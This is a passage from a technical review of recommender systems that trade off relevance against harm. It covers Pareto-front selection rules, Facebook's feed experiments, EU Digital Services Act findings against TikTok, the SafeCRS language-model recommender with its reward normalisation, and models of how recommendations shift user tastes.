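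Training uses a weighted sum, $\pi_c L_c + \pi_o L_o$, where $L_c$ is the click loss, $L_o$ is the order loss and the weights add up to 1. The software draws the weights at random throughout training and feeds them to the model as an extra input, so the model learns how to behave under each setting. After training, anyone who wants a 70:30 balance enters 0.7 and 0.3. The draws favour the extremes, with about 41% putting over 90% of the weight on one goal.

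Such a model may learn to ignore the weights and behave almost the same at every setting. To prevent this, Wilm and colleagues add a term that pushes $\pi_c L_c$ and $\pi_o L_o$ towards equal size. If the weight on clicks is 0.8 and the weight on orders is 0.2, the products are equal only when the order loss is four times the click loss. A different setting requires a different ratio, so the model has to respond to the weights.

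The flexibility reduced accuracy only slightly, if at all. With all the weight on clicks, the share of clicked products that the model ranked in its top 20 was 2.2% lower than for an earlier click-only model on one public dataset, 1.1% lower on another and 2.8% higher on the third. Training took no longer than it does for a single goal. However, these comparisons cover only one end of the front, and don't show whether the model does as well when set to 50:50 as a model trained only for 50:50. Like any method that uses a weighted sum, this one also can't reliably reach models inside the outer edge of the front.

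In a live test, Wilm and colleagues gave four groups of customers different settings of the same model. As expected from the offline results, customers clicked more when the setting favoured clicks and bought more often after clicking when it favoured orders. A platform could use the same design to limit harm, with one setting for adults and a more cautious one for minors, but it would have to check that each setting stays within its harm limit.

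### Finding out which offline measures to trust

A model with adjustable weights can also help a team check its offline metrics. Before launch, the team has only scores calculated from old logs, which may not predict what users do. Wilm and Normann (2025), in *Identifying Offline Metrics that Predict Online Impact*, ran one model at five settings, each for a fifth of OTTO's users, and compared the offline scores at each setting with live results from about 26.5 million impressions over two weeks.

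They used two offline scores. Recall@20 is the share of clicked products that the model ranks in its top 20, and order density is the share of those top-20 clicked products that the customer then ordered. If a test set has 1,000 clicks, of which 500 are in the top 20 and 20 of those led to orders, recall is 0.50 and order density is 0.04. Multiplying them gives 0.02, the share of all clicks that were in the top 20 and led to an order.

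| Offline score | Live result | Change in live result when the offline score rises by 1% (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@20 | Click-through rate | +0.90% (0.87 to 0.93) |
| Order density | Orders per click | +1.26% (0.33 to 2.19) |
| Recall × order density | Units sold | +0.76% (0.56 to 0.97) |
| Recall@20 | Orders per click | −0.20% (−0.37 to −0.04) |

Settings with higher recall brought more clicks but fewer orders per click. The increase in clicks was large enough that OTTO still sold more units.

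The intervals are probably too narrow, because the analysis treats 26.5 million impressions as separate observations even though the offline scores took only five values. All five settings came from one model, so recall rose as order density fell, and the experiment can't fully separate their effects. A new model that raised recall in some other way might not increase clicks by the same amount.

The design would work well for studying harm. A team could run one model at five harm weights and see which offline measure, such as a classifier's score or the safety violation ratio, best predicts users' complaints or survey answers. Orders per click had by far the widest interval because orders are rare. Reports of harm are usually even rarer, so the test would need many more impressions.

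### A separate trade-off for each user

*PreferRec* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) looks for a different balance for each user when re-ranking. It creates a population of possible lists for each user and scores them on accuracy, diversity and novelty. It then combines good lists, makes random changes and keeps the lists that no other list dominates. A neural network learns from all the users' populations which items tend to appear in good lists for a given balance. Every few rounds, the network adds suggestions to each population, so the search for one user benefits from what worked for others.

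On a combined score for the three goals, PreferRec beat the best alternative by 12% on film data and by 20% on grocery and beauty products. However, its accuracy figures are puzzling. On the grocery data, PreferRec placed the user's next choice in the top five 69% of the time, compared with 39% for the best of its three base models. PreferRec only rearranges a base model's candidates, and it measures accuracy during the search by the base model's own score, so it's hard to see where such a large improvement comes from. The hit rate also falls slightly when the list grows from five items to ten, which is impossible if the longer list contains the shorter one. It would be wise to reproduce these results before relying on them.

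Personal trade-offs make sense for diversity, because some people like variety more than others. Inferring a personal trade-off for harm from behaviour would be dangerous, because someone with an eating disorder may watch dieting videos to the end. A personal harm setting should be based instead on something like the user's explicit choice or age.

PreferRec does not include harm among its objectives, which is typical. Nearly all the tests of these methods balance accuracy or clicks with revenue, orders, recency, diversity, novelty or fairness. The mathematics works for any loss with a usable gradient, including one that measures harm, but the published performance figures may not carry over, because harm labels are scarce and often wrong, while sales and prices are easy to record accurately. A modest error in the balance is also more serious with harm, because it could hurt someone, whereas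 with novelty it makes a feed a little duller.

### Rules for picking a point

Once a team has mapped the possible trade-offs, it needs a way to choose a model. *Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation* (Paparella, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed method for this, and notes that many papers don't explain how they chose the model they recommend. The table below shows an invented Pareto front with five models. The fourth column gives the quality lost for each percentage point of harm removed, compared with the model in the row above.

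| Model | Quality (NDCG@10) | Harmful share of top ten | Quality lost per point of harm removed | Distance to the ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 11% | – | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.390 | 7% | 0.0025 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.365 | 5% | 0.0125 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.340 | 3% | 0.0125 | 0.63 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 1% | 0.0200 | 1.00 |

With a harm ceiling of 3%, the choice is Model 4, the higher-quality of the two models within the limit. Another option is to choose the knee of the curve, the point where it bends most sharply, which is Model 2. Removing harm lowers quality only slightly up to Model 2, but five times as much per point of harm after it.

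The distance rule leads to Model 3, the model closest to a hypothetical ideal that combines the best quality on the list (0.400) with the least harm (1%). To make the two scales comparable, the team converts each so that the worst value on the list is 0 and the best is 1. Model 3 then has a quality of 0.65 and a safety of 0.60, so its distance from the ideal is $\sqrt{0.35^2 + 0.40^2} = 0.53$.

So three reasonable rules give three different models, with harm ranging from 3% to 7%. The distance rule is also fragile. If the team deletes Model 5, which nobody was going to deploy, the worst quality on the list becomes 0.340 and the least harm becomes 3%. Every converted score then changes, and the nearest model becomes Model 2, which raises harm from 5% to 7%. If the team skips the conversion and measures the distance from a quality of 1 and a harm of 0, the rule selects Model 1, the most harmful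 model.

Something similar happened with real data when Paparella and colleagues compared search systems on accuracy and speed. They didn't rescale the two goals, and the time per document was only millionths of a second, so speed had practically no effect on the distance. The rule selected a system with an NDCG of 0.5228 that took 15 microseconds per document. The hypervolume rule, which picks the point that forms the largest rectangle with a chosen "worst" corner, selected one with an NDCG of 0.5179 that took 1.8 microseconds. Without rescaling, a rare harm, such as a report rate that varies between 1 and 5 in 10,000, could also have practically no effect on the distance. The hypervolume rule doesn't have a fixed answer either, since moving the corner can change which point it selects.

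Paparella and colleagues propose a variation that gives each user their own ideal point and selects the system with the lowest sum of squared distances from those points. Suppose one system shows two users 4% harmful items each, while another shows one user none and the other 8%. Average harm is 4% in both. If the ideal is zero for both users, the squares add up to 32 for the first system and 64 for the second, so this rule selects the first, which is an advantage over rules that use only averages.

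The rules based on the shape of the curve don't account for how bad the harm is. Model 2 might be fine if the harmful items in the table were clickbait, but 7% would be indefensible if they encouraged self-harm, and the knee would be in the same place either way. The ceiling is the only rule that requires a judgement about severity.

Picking the highest-quality model under a harm ceiling can still be a poor choice. With a ceiling of 11%, the team would pick Model 1, although Model 2 has four percentage points less harm and only 0.01 lower quality. A sensible procedure is to set the ceiling first, based on the severity of the harm, and then check whether the next less harmful model loses little enough quality to be the better choice.

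### Who chooses in practice

Mitrevski and colleagues write that domain experts or business stakeholders usually make the final choice. Facebook is a well-documented case. *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, The New York Times, 2020) describes a series of the company's experiments called "P(Bad for the World)". Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were good or bad for the world, and found that they were more likely to call a post bad if it had a large audience. A team then trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad and moved those posts down in the feed.

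In early tests, people saw less of this material, but they also opened Facebook less often. Executives closely watched that number, known internally as sessions. According to an internal summary that the reporters reviewed, "the results were good except that it led to a decrease in sessions". The team then tried a model that demoted more posts, but less strongly. This left more of the objectionable posts in the feed, but sessions and time spent didn't fall, and Facebook approved this version.

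In effect, Facebook reduced harm only as far as its limit on lost sessions allowed. On the invented front, a rule that allows no loss of quality leads to Model 1, however harmful it is. The report doesn't include how much sessions dropped, so outsiders can't work out how much engagement Facebook would have lost with the stronger version.

In partial defence of Facebook, its spokesman Joe Osborne told the newspaper that the company never changed the feed solely because of the effect on time spent. On the two-selves model, a fall in sessions may also mean that users were getting less of something they valued. But the survey was about harm to the world, and people can enjoy a post that misleads or endangers others. The number of sessions doesn't measure that kind of harm, so a company shouldn't use it to decide how much harm is acceptable.

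According to the same report, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, agreed days after the 2020 US election to give more weight in the ranking to the company's internal scores for the quality of news publishers. Mainstream outlets became more visible and highly partisan pages less so. Some employees wanted to keep the change, but an executive, Guy Rosen, said the company had never planned to make it permanent.

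### What European law requires

In the European Union, platforms no longer make this choice entirely on their own. The Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks from the design of their recommenders. These platforms must also offer a version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling the user. All platforms that minors can use, except the smallest, must also protect minors' privacy, safety and security.

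The European Commission applied these rules to TikTok's main feed on 6 November 2026. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which the more a user interacts with one kind of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission considers this harmful when the content is about subjects such as sadness, isolation or body image, especially for minors and vulnerable adults. The preliminary finding covers TikTok's assessment of the risk and its measures to reduce it.

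*Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) reports that TikTok called the Commission's statements "fundamentally inaccurate". It draws on research by Amnesty International, in which an account posing as a child went from a few sad videos to a stream of depressive ones, some about suicidal thoughts, in less than an hour.

The Commission had already issued several related findings in 2026. In February it objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, which it said could put users on "autopilot" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). In July it found fault with Facebook and Instagram over addictive features, including personalised recommendation algorithms (MediaPost, 2026, *EU Commission*). Later that month it criticised TikTok's protection of minors (Chen, 2026, *EU says TikTok hasn’t done enough to ensure minors'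 safety*).

All of these findings are preliminary. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), about scam advertisements, sets out the next steps. The company can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing. If the Commission still holds its view, it can issue a formal decision and a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of $186 billion in 2025, which would make its maximum fine about $11 billion.

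The Commission asks for measures that are "reasonable, proportionate and effective", but that standard doesn't set a harm limit, define a harm label or specify how much quality a platform must give up. On the invented trade-off front, it leaves the choice between Models 2, 3 and 4 open but makes Model 1 hard to defend, because a large reduction in harm was available for very little loss of quality. A regulator can make that argument only if it can see the alternatives, so it would help to require platforms to disclose the trade-offs they rejected as well as the one they deployed.

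The TikTok finding also shows that the harm axis can miss the harm of repeated exposure. A platform could deploy Model 5, with only 1% of its recommendations labelled harmful, and still show a teenager 100 sad videos in a row, each harmless on its own. To capture that risk, the map would need to measure repeated exposure over a whole session and include a separate curve for minors.

Dittmer argues that the law's main weakness is that it relies on platforms' own risk reports without clear enough standards for judging them. Regulators then have to prove that a platform has done too little. Dittmer would instead set binding design standards, possibly through the proposed EU Kids Act and Digital Fairness Act, and require companies to prove with specific evidence that they comply. Her proposals include ending infinite scroll and autoplay, and basing feeds on preferences that users have expressly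 stated. Rules like these are easier to check than a harm rate, but platforms would still decide how much weight a ranking formula gives to harm.

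## Training a language-model recommender on relevance and personal safety

Nearly all the methods in the previous section balance accuracy with something other than harm. SafeCRS, which Hao and colleagues developed along with the SafeRec benchmark, trains a recommender to name films the user wants while avoiding films that would upset that particular user. In this conversational recommender, the user describes what they want in a chat, and a language model replies with ten titles. The model writes the titles itself, so there are no candidate scores for engineers to lower. In training, the model first imitates edited examples and then learns from the scores its own lists receive.

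### Imitating a filter

The examples began as lists of films that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, had recommended in reply to users' requests. SafeRec's risk score flagged the films that broke the user's constraint, and the software removed them. Each finished example has a reasoning block and a solution block. The reasoning block gives the constraint, every removed film with its risk score and the reason for removing it, and the number of films left. The solution block lists only the remaining films. If GPT-4o had recommended ten thrillers to someone who avoids horror, and three had a risk score above the threshold of 0.66, the reasoning block would list those three and the solution block the other seven.

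This stage, called supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to give higher probability to the words of the example answers. It learns to reproduce the filter's decisions from memory, including the risk scores the model writes in the reasoning block.

Hao and colleagues chose the constraints in these examples so that the lists would contain something to remove. They gave a language model the conversation and GPT-4o's list and asked it which sensitivity the list was most likely to violate, excluding any that contradicted the user's request. For the second stage, the language model saw only the conversation.

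### Three rewards

The second stage uses reinforcement learning. For each request, the model writes eight lists, and software gives every title three rewards:

- The relevance reward is 1 if the title is in the answer key and the release year is within two years of the correct one. Otherwise it is 0.
- The safety reward is $-\lambda v_k/\log_2(k+1)$, where $v_k$ is again 1 for an unsafe title at rank $k$ and 0 for a safe one. The rank discount is the same as in S-DCG, so with $\lambda = 1$ an unsafe film costs 1 point at rank 1 and 0.29 at rank 10.
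- The length reward is a bonus for a list of exactly ten titles. A list of eight instead loses a fifth of the bonus amount. Without this reward, the model could avoid safety penalties by recommending fewer films.

Training then makes choices with higher rewards more likely, while a small penalty keeps the model close to the version from the first stage.

Relevance hits are rare because a request for a tense thriller might have hundreds of good answers, but the answer key contains only the few that Reddit users happened to name. Even GPT-5.2, the most accurate model in the film tests, found only 14% of the answers in the key with ten suggestions.

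### Why adding the raw rewards fails

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used training method, compares several answers to the same request. It calculates each answer's advantage by adding up the answer's rewards, subtracting the group's average and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely.

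Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reversed the order. Their method normalises each reward separately and then adds the results:

$$A_j = \sum_i w_i\, \frac{r_{ij} - \text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{std}(r_i)},$$

where $r_{ij}$ is reward $i$ for answer $j$, and $w_i$ is the weight on that reward. Here are both calculations for four invented lists, scored as whole lists for simplicity. All four contain ten films, so the length reward is the same for each and drops out.

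| List | Relevance | Safety | Raw sum | Advantage from raw sum | Normalised relevance | Normalised safety | Advantage from normalised rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.57 | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.94 | −0.50 | 1.22 | 0.72 |
| C | 0 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.19 | −0.50 | 0 | −0.50 |
| D | 0 | −3.0 | −3.0 | −1.32 | −0.50 | −1.22 | −1.72 |

Relevance has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so A's single hit becomes (1 − 0.25)/0.5 = 1.5. Safety has a mean of −1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.22, so B's clean list becomes 1.5/1.22 = 1.22.

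In the raw sum, the safety scores range over 3 points and the relevance scores over only 1, so safety largely determines the order. A is the only list with a film from the answer key, yet training encourages B more. When the rewards are normalised first, A's advantage is about twice B's. (The full method also normalises the totals across the whole training batch, which keeps them at a steady size without changing this order.)

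That isn't clearly an improvement for the user. A's penalty of 1.5 could come from unsafe films at ranks 1 and 3, while B has no unsafe films. Normalising stops common penalties from outweighing rare hits, but it doesn't put safety first. A team that wanted to do that would need to give safety a larger weight.

The balance also changes during training. Hao and colleagues describe the safety reward as denser than the relevance reward. This is true at first, when around a fifth of the films that Llama-3.1-8B recommends break the constraint. After the first stage, only 1.4% of its top ten films do, so violations may be about as rare as hits, in which case normalising would magnify both.

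Adding the raw rewards can also give the same advantages whether one answer is slightly or much better than another. Liu and colleagues consider two answers scored on two yes/no goals. If the first meets neither goal and the second meets one, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. The advantages are the same if the second meets both goals. Normalising each reward before adding them changes the advantages in this second case to −1.41 and +1.41, so training responds more strongly to an answer that meets both goals than to one that meets only one.

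### Evidence from other tasks

Hao and colleagues did not compare their method with adding the raw rewards, so the evidence for normalising each reward comes from other tasks. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, to solve maths problems in at most 4,000 tokens (pieces of words). The table gives the results on AIME, a hard mathematics competition.

| Model | Problems solved | Answers over the length limit |
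|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 29.8% | 91.5% |
| Rewards added, then normalised | 23.1% | 10.8% |
| Rewards normalised, then added | 29.4% | 6.5% |

Normalising first almost eliminated the loss of accuracy. But with either method, the model learned the easier goal first, reaching nearly the full length reward within about 100 training steps while its accuracy fell. On a larger model, cutting the weight on length to 0.5 barely changed how often answers ran over the limit, but cutting it to 0.25 had a clear effect.

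Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. On the larger model, this raised the share of AIME problems solved from 53.1% to 57.7%, while overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%.

A recommender team shouldn't copy that rule directly. Safety is the easier goal in SafeCRS, since a list of dull, harmless films satisfies it. Under the same rule, the model would be rewarded for safety only in lists with a hit, so it would have no incentive to keep the other lists safe. A team that puts safety first could instead reward hits only in lists with no violations, although the model would then earn that already rare reward even less often.

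### Results on films and games

Hao and colleagues trained four open models. Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters, improved the most in safety without losing much relevance. The table compares its film recommendations with those of two OpenAI models that had no SafeCRS training. The safety violation ratio (SVR) is the share of the recommended list that breaks the user's constraint.

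| Model | SVR@5 | Recall@5 | Recall@10 | NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.4454 | 0.0705 | 0.1128 | 0.0664 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.3508 | 0.0827 | 0.1379 | 0.0815 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with SafeCRS | 0.0122 | 0.0774 | 0.1111 | 0.0737 |

By this measure, a list of five films from GPT-5.2 contains 1.75 unsafe ones on average. The trained model recommends about one unsafe film per 16 lists, or 96.5% fewer. Its recall is 6% lower than GPT-5.2's for five films and 19% lower for ten.

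Hao and colleagues call this quality "competitive", which is fair for the top five but overstated for the top ten. The comparison can't show how much of the loss comes from safety training, because GPT-5.2 is a different and presumably much larger model. Training the same Llama model for relevance alone would allow a fairer comparison. *Rank-GRPO* (2025), the source of SafeRec's film conversations, describes a suitable method that starts with imitation and then uses reinforcement learning on ranked lists.

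Most of the improvement came from the first stage:

| Llama-3.1-8B | Films: SVR@5 | Films: Recall@10 | Games: SVR@5 | Games: Recall@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.2177 | 0.0676 | 0.0471 | 0.0591 |
| After imitation | 0.0224 | 0.1059 | 0.0316 | 0.2468 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.0122 | 0.1111 | 0.0189 | 0.2907 |

On films, imitation accounts for 95% of the total fall in violations and 88% of the rise in recall. Reinforcement learning then nearly halved the remaining violations. Its effect on recall was small enough to be chance, since a recall near 0.11 measured on 1,212 test conversations has a standard error of up to 0.009. Reinforcement learning did more for the smallest model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B, raising its Recall@5 from 0.047 to 0.073 and lowering its SVR@5 from 0.018 to 0.001.

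On games, Llama-3.1-8B trained with SafeCRS had half of GPT-5.2's violation rate and nearly seven times its Recall@10, but the comparison favoured it because it had learned in training which games were in the benchmark's catalogue, and the baselines hadn't. GPT-5.2's recall hardly rose when its list grew from five games to ten, from 0.0422 to 0.0426, while on films it rose by two-thirds. Perhaps many of the games it suggested weren't in the catalogue or didn't match the titles there.

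Training raised the violation rate on games for the other three models. For example, Qwen3-8B's rate rose from 0.9% to 2.3%. Before training, these models recommended few games that the benchmark could recognise, so it had little to flag. Their low starting rates are therefore a poor measure of safety, as Hao and colleagues note about some of the baselines.

### Changing the threshold and the weight

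Hao and colleagues also varied two settings for Llama-3.1-8B on films.

| Setting | Recall@10 | SVR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk threshold 0.50 | 0.1075 | 0.0050 |
| Risk threshold 0.66 (default) | 0.1111 | 0.0087 |
| Risk threshold 0.80 | 0.1132 | 0.0130 |
| Safety weight 0.5 | 0.1118 | 0.0110 |
| Safety weight 1.0 (default) | 0.1111 | 0.0087 |
| Safety weight 2.0 | 0.1095 | 0.0060 |

The threshold rows understate the difference in safety, because each model is tested at the threshold it was trained with. A film with a risk of 0.7 counts as a violation in the first row but not in the third. If the third model were tested at 0.50, its SVR could only stay the same or rise, so at that threshold its lists contain at least 2.6 times as many violations as the first model's.

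Raising the safety weight from 0.5 to 2 cut violations by 45%. Hao and colleagues write that recall changed by less than 0.3% across this range. That is correct in percentage points, but recall is only about 11%, so the relative loss is 2%. This loss is still small compared with the reduction in violations.

Another appendix gives very different weights of 30 for relevance and 0.1 each for safety and length. These would give the four invented lists advantages of 45 for A, −14.9 for B, −15.0 for C and −15.1 for D. Training would hardly distinguish B, which has no unsafe films, from D, the least safe list. Violations might still fall, because every film in the answer key has passed the risk check, so rewarding hits also favours safe films. But anyone trying to reproduce SafeCRS needs to know which weights produced the published results.

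Changing the penalty size $\lambda$ in the safety reward doesn't resolve this. Doubling $\lambda$ doubles both the penalties and their standard deviation, so normalising cancels the change. Only the weight applied after normalising has a real effect.

### Whether the other models had a fair chance

None of the baselines had a safety mechanism, but they were probably given the user's constraint, because Hao and colleagues used the conversations with the added constraint sentences for both training and evaluation. They don't print the baselines' prompts, so we can't confirm this. Running GPT-5.2 with and without the added sentence would show how much of its 35% violation rate comes from failing to follow a stated request.

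Some of that rate probably comes from a mismatch between the added sentences and the scoring rules. One sentence is "I don't want to watch disaster movies", but the benchmark marks a film as unsafe if it has a car crash or gun violence. Another is a request for "LGBTQ+ friendly movies", but a sympathetic film is marked unsafe if an LGBT character dies. A model can follow the sentence and still break rules it has never seen. SafeCRS learned those rules in training, because the same risk score was used to edit its examples, set its rewards and grade its results.

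The sentences come from templates, with four or five versions for most film sensitivities. SafeCRS was trained and tested on the same kind of wording, so its results may not carry over to people who describe a phobia in their own words or only hint at it. The paper presents the problem as inferring sensitivities from conversation, but it mostly tests whether the model follows a plainly stated request.

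The choice of sensitivities may also have made the baselines look worse. For the first training stage, a language model picked the sensitivity that a GPT-4o list was most likely to violate. If the sensitivities in the test conversations were chosen the same way, models that recommend films similar to GPT-4o's picks would have unusually high violation rates.

The human check described earlier doesn't answer these questions, because all 150 lists came from the two Qwen models. It supports the finding that those two have low violation rates, but it included no lists from Llama-3.1-8B or GPT-5.2, so nobody has confirmed that people would object to a third of GPT-5.2's films.

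### The missing comparison with a filter

The most important baseline that Hao and colleagues left out is a simple filter. GPT-5.2 could suggest extra films, and software could remove any that the risk score flags. About 34% of the model's top ten films are unsafe, so around 15 suggestions would usually leave ten. The filtered list would have an SVR of zero on this benchmark, because the filter and the test would use the same score.

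Filtering wouldn't lower recall, because the answer key already excludes films that the risk score marks as unsafe. The filter therefore can't remove any hits, and the films that move up to replace the removed ones may add some. On this benchmark, GPT-5.2 with a filter would have no measured violations and a Recall@10 of at least 0.1379, compared with 0.1111 for SafeCRS.

A filter needs to know the user's sensitivity and look up every title in a database. A trained model can work without one, and it might avoid a harmful film that the database doesn't include. That would be an advantage, but SafeRec can't measure it because the benchmark has no proper safety label for films without complete records.

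There are also errors in the published safety scores. As noted earlier, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, has an S-DCG that is impossibly high for its violation rate. The same is true of Qwen3-8B, whose reported S-DCG@5 is 0.039 although its SVR@5 allows at most 0.0065. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B are possible, so these errors don't directly undermine the main comparison. Hao and colleagues have released their code and trained models, so others should be able to recalculate all the scores.

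### Correcting steps that make one goal worse

SafeCRS sets the balance between its goals when it adds up the rewards. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RACO, a method that instead corrects each training step when the goals conflict. RACO trains on pairs of answers, with a label for which answer is better on each goal, so the more helpful answer in a pair may also be the more harmful one.

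RACO starts with the weighted average of the goals' gradients, $g_0$, and adds a correction:

$$G = g_0 + c\,\|g_0\|\,\frac{p_1 g_1 + p_2 g_2}{\|p_1 g_1 + p_2 g_2\|}.$$

Here $c$ limits the size of the correction, and $p_1$ and $p_2$ are its weights on the two gradients. An earlier method, CAGrad, chooses these weights to maximise the smaller of the two goals' improvements. Chen and colleagues found that this could favour the less important goal too strongly, so they capped each $p_i$ at the weight the operator had given the corresponding goal.

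The previous section's example had a preference gradient of (1, 0) and a harm gradient of (−0.5, 1). With weights of 0.8 on preference and 0.2 on harm, $g_0$ is (0.7, 0.2). If $c$ is 0.8, CAGrad chooses correction weights of 0.11 on preference and 0.89 on harm. The cap lowers the harm weight to 0.20.

| Method | Rate at which preference loss falls | Rate at which harm loss falls |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.70 | −0.15 (harm rises) |
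| CAGrad | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| RACO | 0.74 | 0.41 |

The weighted sum makes harm worse, while both corrected steps improve both goals. RACO gives more of the improvement to preference, which has the larger weight.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, any point RACO converges to is also a stationary point of the weighted sum. The correction changes the path training takes, but the operator still faces the difficulty of choosing the weights.

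In a test of how helpful and harmless chatbot answers were, GPT-5.1 compared RACO with two other methods across four models and three sets of weights, with instructions to put harmlessness first. RACO won more than half the time in 18 of the 24 comparisons. The reported percentages all fit a test of 83 prompts, which would make the margin of error about 11 percentage points. On that basis, RACO had nine clear wins and no clear losses, and the other 15 results were within the margin of error.

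All six results below 50% occurred when harmlessness had at least half the weight. Chen and colleagues explain that, when harmlessness had a high weight, RACO traded a little harmlessness for much more helpfulness. A team with a strict harm limit might not want that trade.

The RACO experiments used summaries and chatbot answers, not recommendations. SafeRec's risk score could automatically label the safer of two film lists, but labeling the more relevant list would be harder because in many pairs neither list would contain a film from the answer key.

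## Allowing for the way recommendations change users

Most of the methods so far treat a user's tastes as fixed, but what people watch can change what they want next. A recommender that shows only harmless videos can still make someone more interested in harmful ones, which they may then look for elsewhere. A recommender trained for long-term engagement may also learn to change people's tastes, because some tastes are easier to satisfy than others.

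### A penalty that changes nothing

In *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (2024), Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues model the first problem. Their recommender never shows harmful items. The user either clicks on a recommended item or ignores the recommendations and chooses from everything available, including harmful material on other sites.

Let $p$ be the probability of a click and $h$ the probability that an item the user finds alone is harmful. The user then ends up with a harmful item with probability $(1-p)h$. With a weight of $\lambda$ on harm, the recommender's objective is

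$$p - \lambda(1-p)h = p(1+\lambda h) - \lambda h.$$

If the user's tastes are fixed, $h$ is fixed too, and the recommender can change only $p$. The objective rises with $p$ for every $\lambda$, so the best policy is to show whatever the user is most likely to click.

Suppose $h$ is 0.2, a thriller has a click probability of 0.80, and a comedy has one of 0.75. With no weight on harm, the thriller scores 0.80 and the comedy 0.75. With a weight of 100, they score −3.20 and −4.25. The thriller scores higher both times, so the penalty doesn't change the feed.

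This result depends on harmful items never being among the recommendations. Suppose a harmful film with a click probability of 0.90 got past the filter. Clicking on it would count as harm, so the total probability of harm would be 0.92, compared with 0.04 for the thriller. Any weight on harm above about 0.11 would then rank the thriller first. Real filters miss many harmful items (the best language model in Saffari and Pierri's test missed 48 of 100 harmful videos), so the theorem doesn't justify removing harm penalties from a real ranking formula.

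### How tastes drift and settle

The penalty starts to matter once recommendations can change $h$. In the model, one list of numbers, $u$, represents the user's tastes, and another, $v$, represents an item. An item's score is $e^{v^\top u}$, so the user prefers items that match their tastes. After each choice, the tastes move towards the chosen item and partly back towards the user's original tastes, $u_0$:

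$$u_{t+1} = \beta u_0 + \alpha v + (1-\alpha-\beta)\,u_t.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the pull of the item, which can differ between harmful and harmless items, and $\beta$ is the pull of the user's original tastes. The full model averages this over all the items the user might choose.

A user might start at 0 on a single scale that puts light comedies at 0 and war films at 1, and then watch only war films. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.15$, the user's taste moves to 0.50, then 0.68, then 0.74, and settles at 0.77, where the two pulls balance.

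Suppose that, in the thriller and comedy example, 30% of what thriller viewers find on their own is harmful once tastes have settled, compared with 10% for comedy viewers. If the click probabilities stay the same, the probability of harm is 0.20 × 0.3 = 0.06 with thrillers and 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 with comedies. The comedy now has the higher score at any weight above 1.4.

Chee and colleagues judge each policy by the tastes it eventually produces, which they call the stationary profile:

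$$\bar u = \frac{\beta u_0 + \sum_v \alpha_v p_v v}{\beta + \sum_v \alpha_v p_v},$$

where $p_v$ is the probability that the user chooses item $v$. The profile is a weighted average of the original tastes and the items the user consumes. But those choices depend on the profile, so $\bar u$ is effectively on both sides of the equation. The solution is to guess a profile, calculate the right-hand side, use the result as the next guess, and repeat until it stops changing.

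Chee and colleagues prove that this works and has only one answer when the lists of numbers are small enough. Rescaling the lists doesn't seem to always satisfy this condition, as they say it can, because their method shrinks the items' numbers and enlarges the user's by the same factor, so the product of the two lists' lengths stays the same. With the settings in their main test, that product would have to be below about 0.0004. At that size, every item would have almost the same score, so the user would have practically no preferences. The calculation still converged in their experiments.

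### Why taking turns fails

One obvious algorithm alternates between finding the best recommendations with the user's tastes held fixed and working out how those recommendations would change the tastes. Chee and colleagues prove that the results can be arbitrarily bad. When tastes are fixed, the best recommendations are the most clickable ones whatever the harm weight, so the weight doesn't affect any step.

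The proof uses two harmless items that the user likes almost equally. The user slightly prefers the first, which resembles a harmful item, while the second is very different from the harmful one. The algorithm recommends the first, and the user's tastes move towards both it and the harmful item. The user then prefers the first item to the second more strongly, so the algorithm keeps recommending it. Recommending the second would have produced about as many clicks with almost no harm.

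"Arbitrarily bad" refers to the objective. If the wrong choice raises the probability of harm by 0.05, it lowers the objective by 5 points at a weight of 100 and by 500 points at a weight of 10,000, though the harm to the user is the same.

### Following the slope through the feedback

The alternative is to change the policy in small steps, as in ordinary training, while accounting for two effects of each step. A step changes clicks and harm directly, at the user's current profile, and it also moves the profile. There is no explicit formula for the profile, but its slope is still available. If $F(\pi, \bar u)$ is the right-hand side of the profile equation under policy $\pi$, then differentiating $\bar u = F(\pi, \bar u)$ gives

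$$\frac{d\bar u}{d\pi} = \left(I - \frac{\partial F}{\partial u}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \pi},$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

Suppose a user has a single taste, for thrillers. Showing slightly more thrillers moves that taste by 0.10 directly, and every move causes a further move half as large, because the user then chooses more thrillers. The total is 0.10 + 0.05 + 0.025 and so on, which adds up to 0.20. The formula gives the same answer in one step, as 0.10/(1 − 0.5), so the algorithm doesn't have to simulate a long viewing history for every small change it considers.

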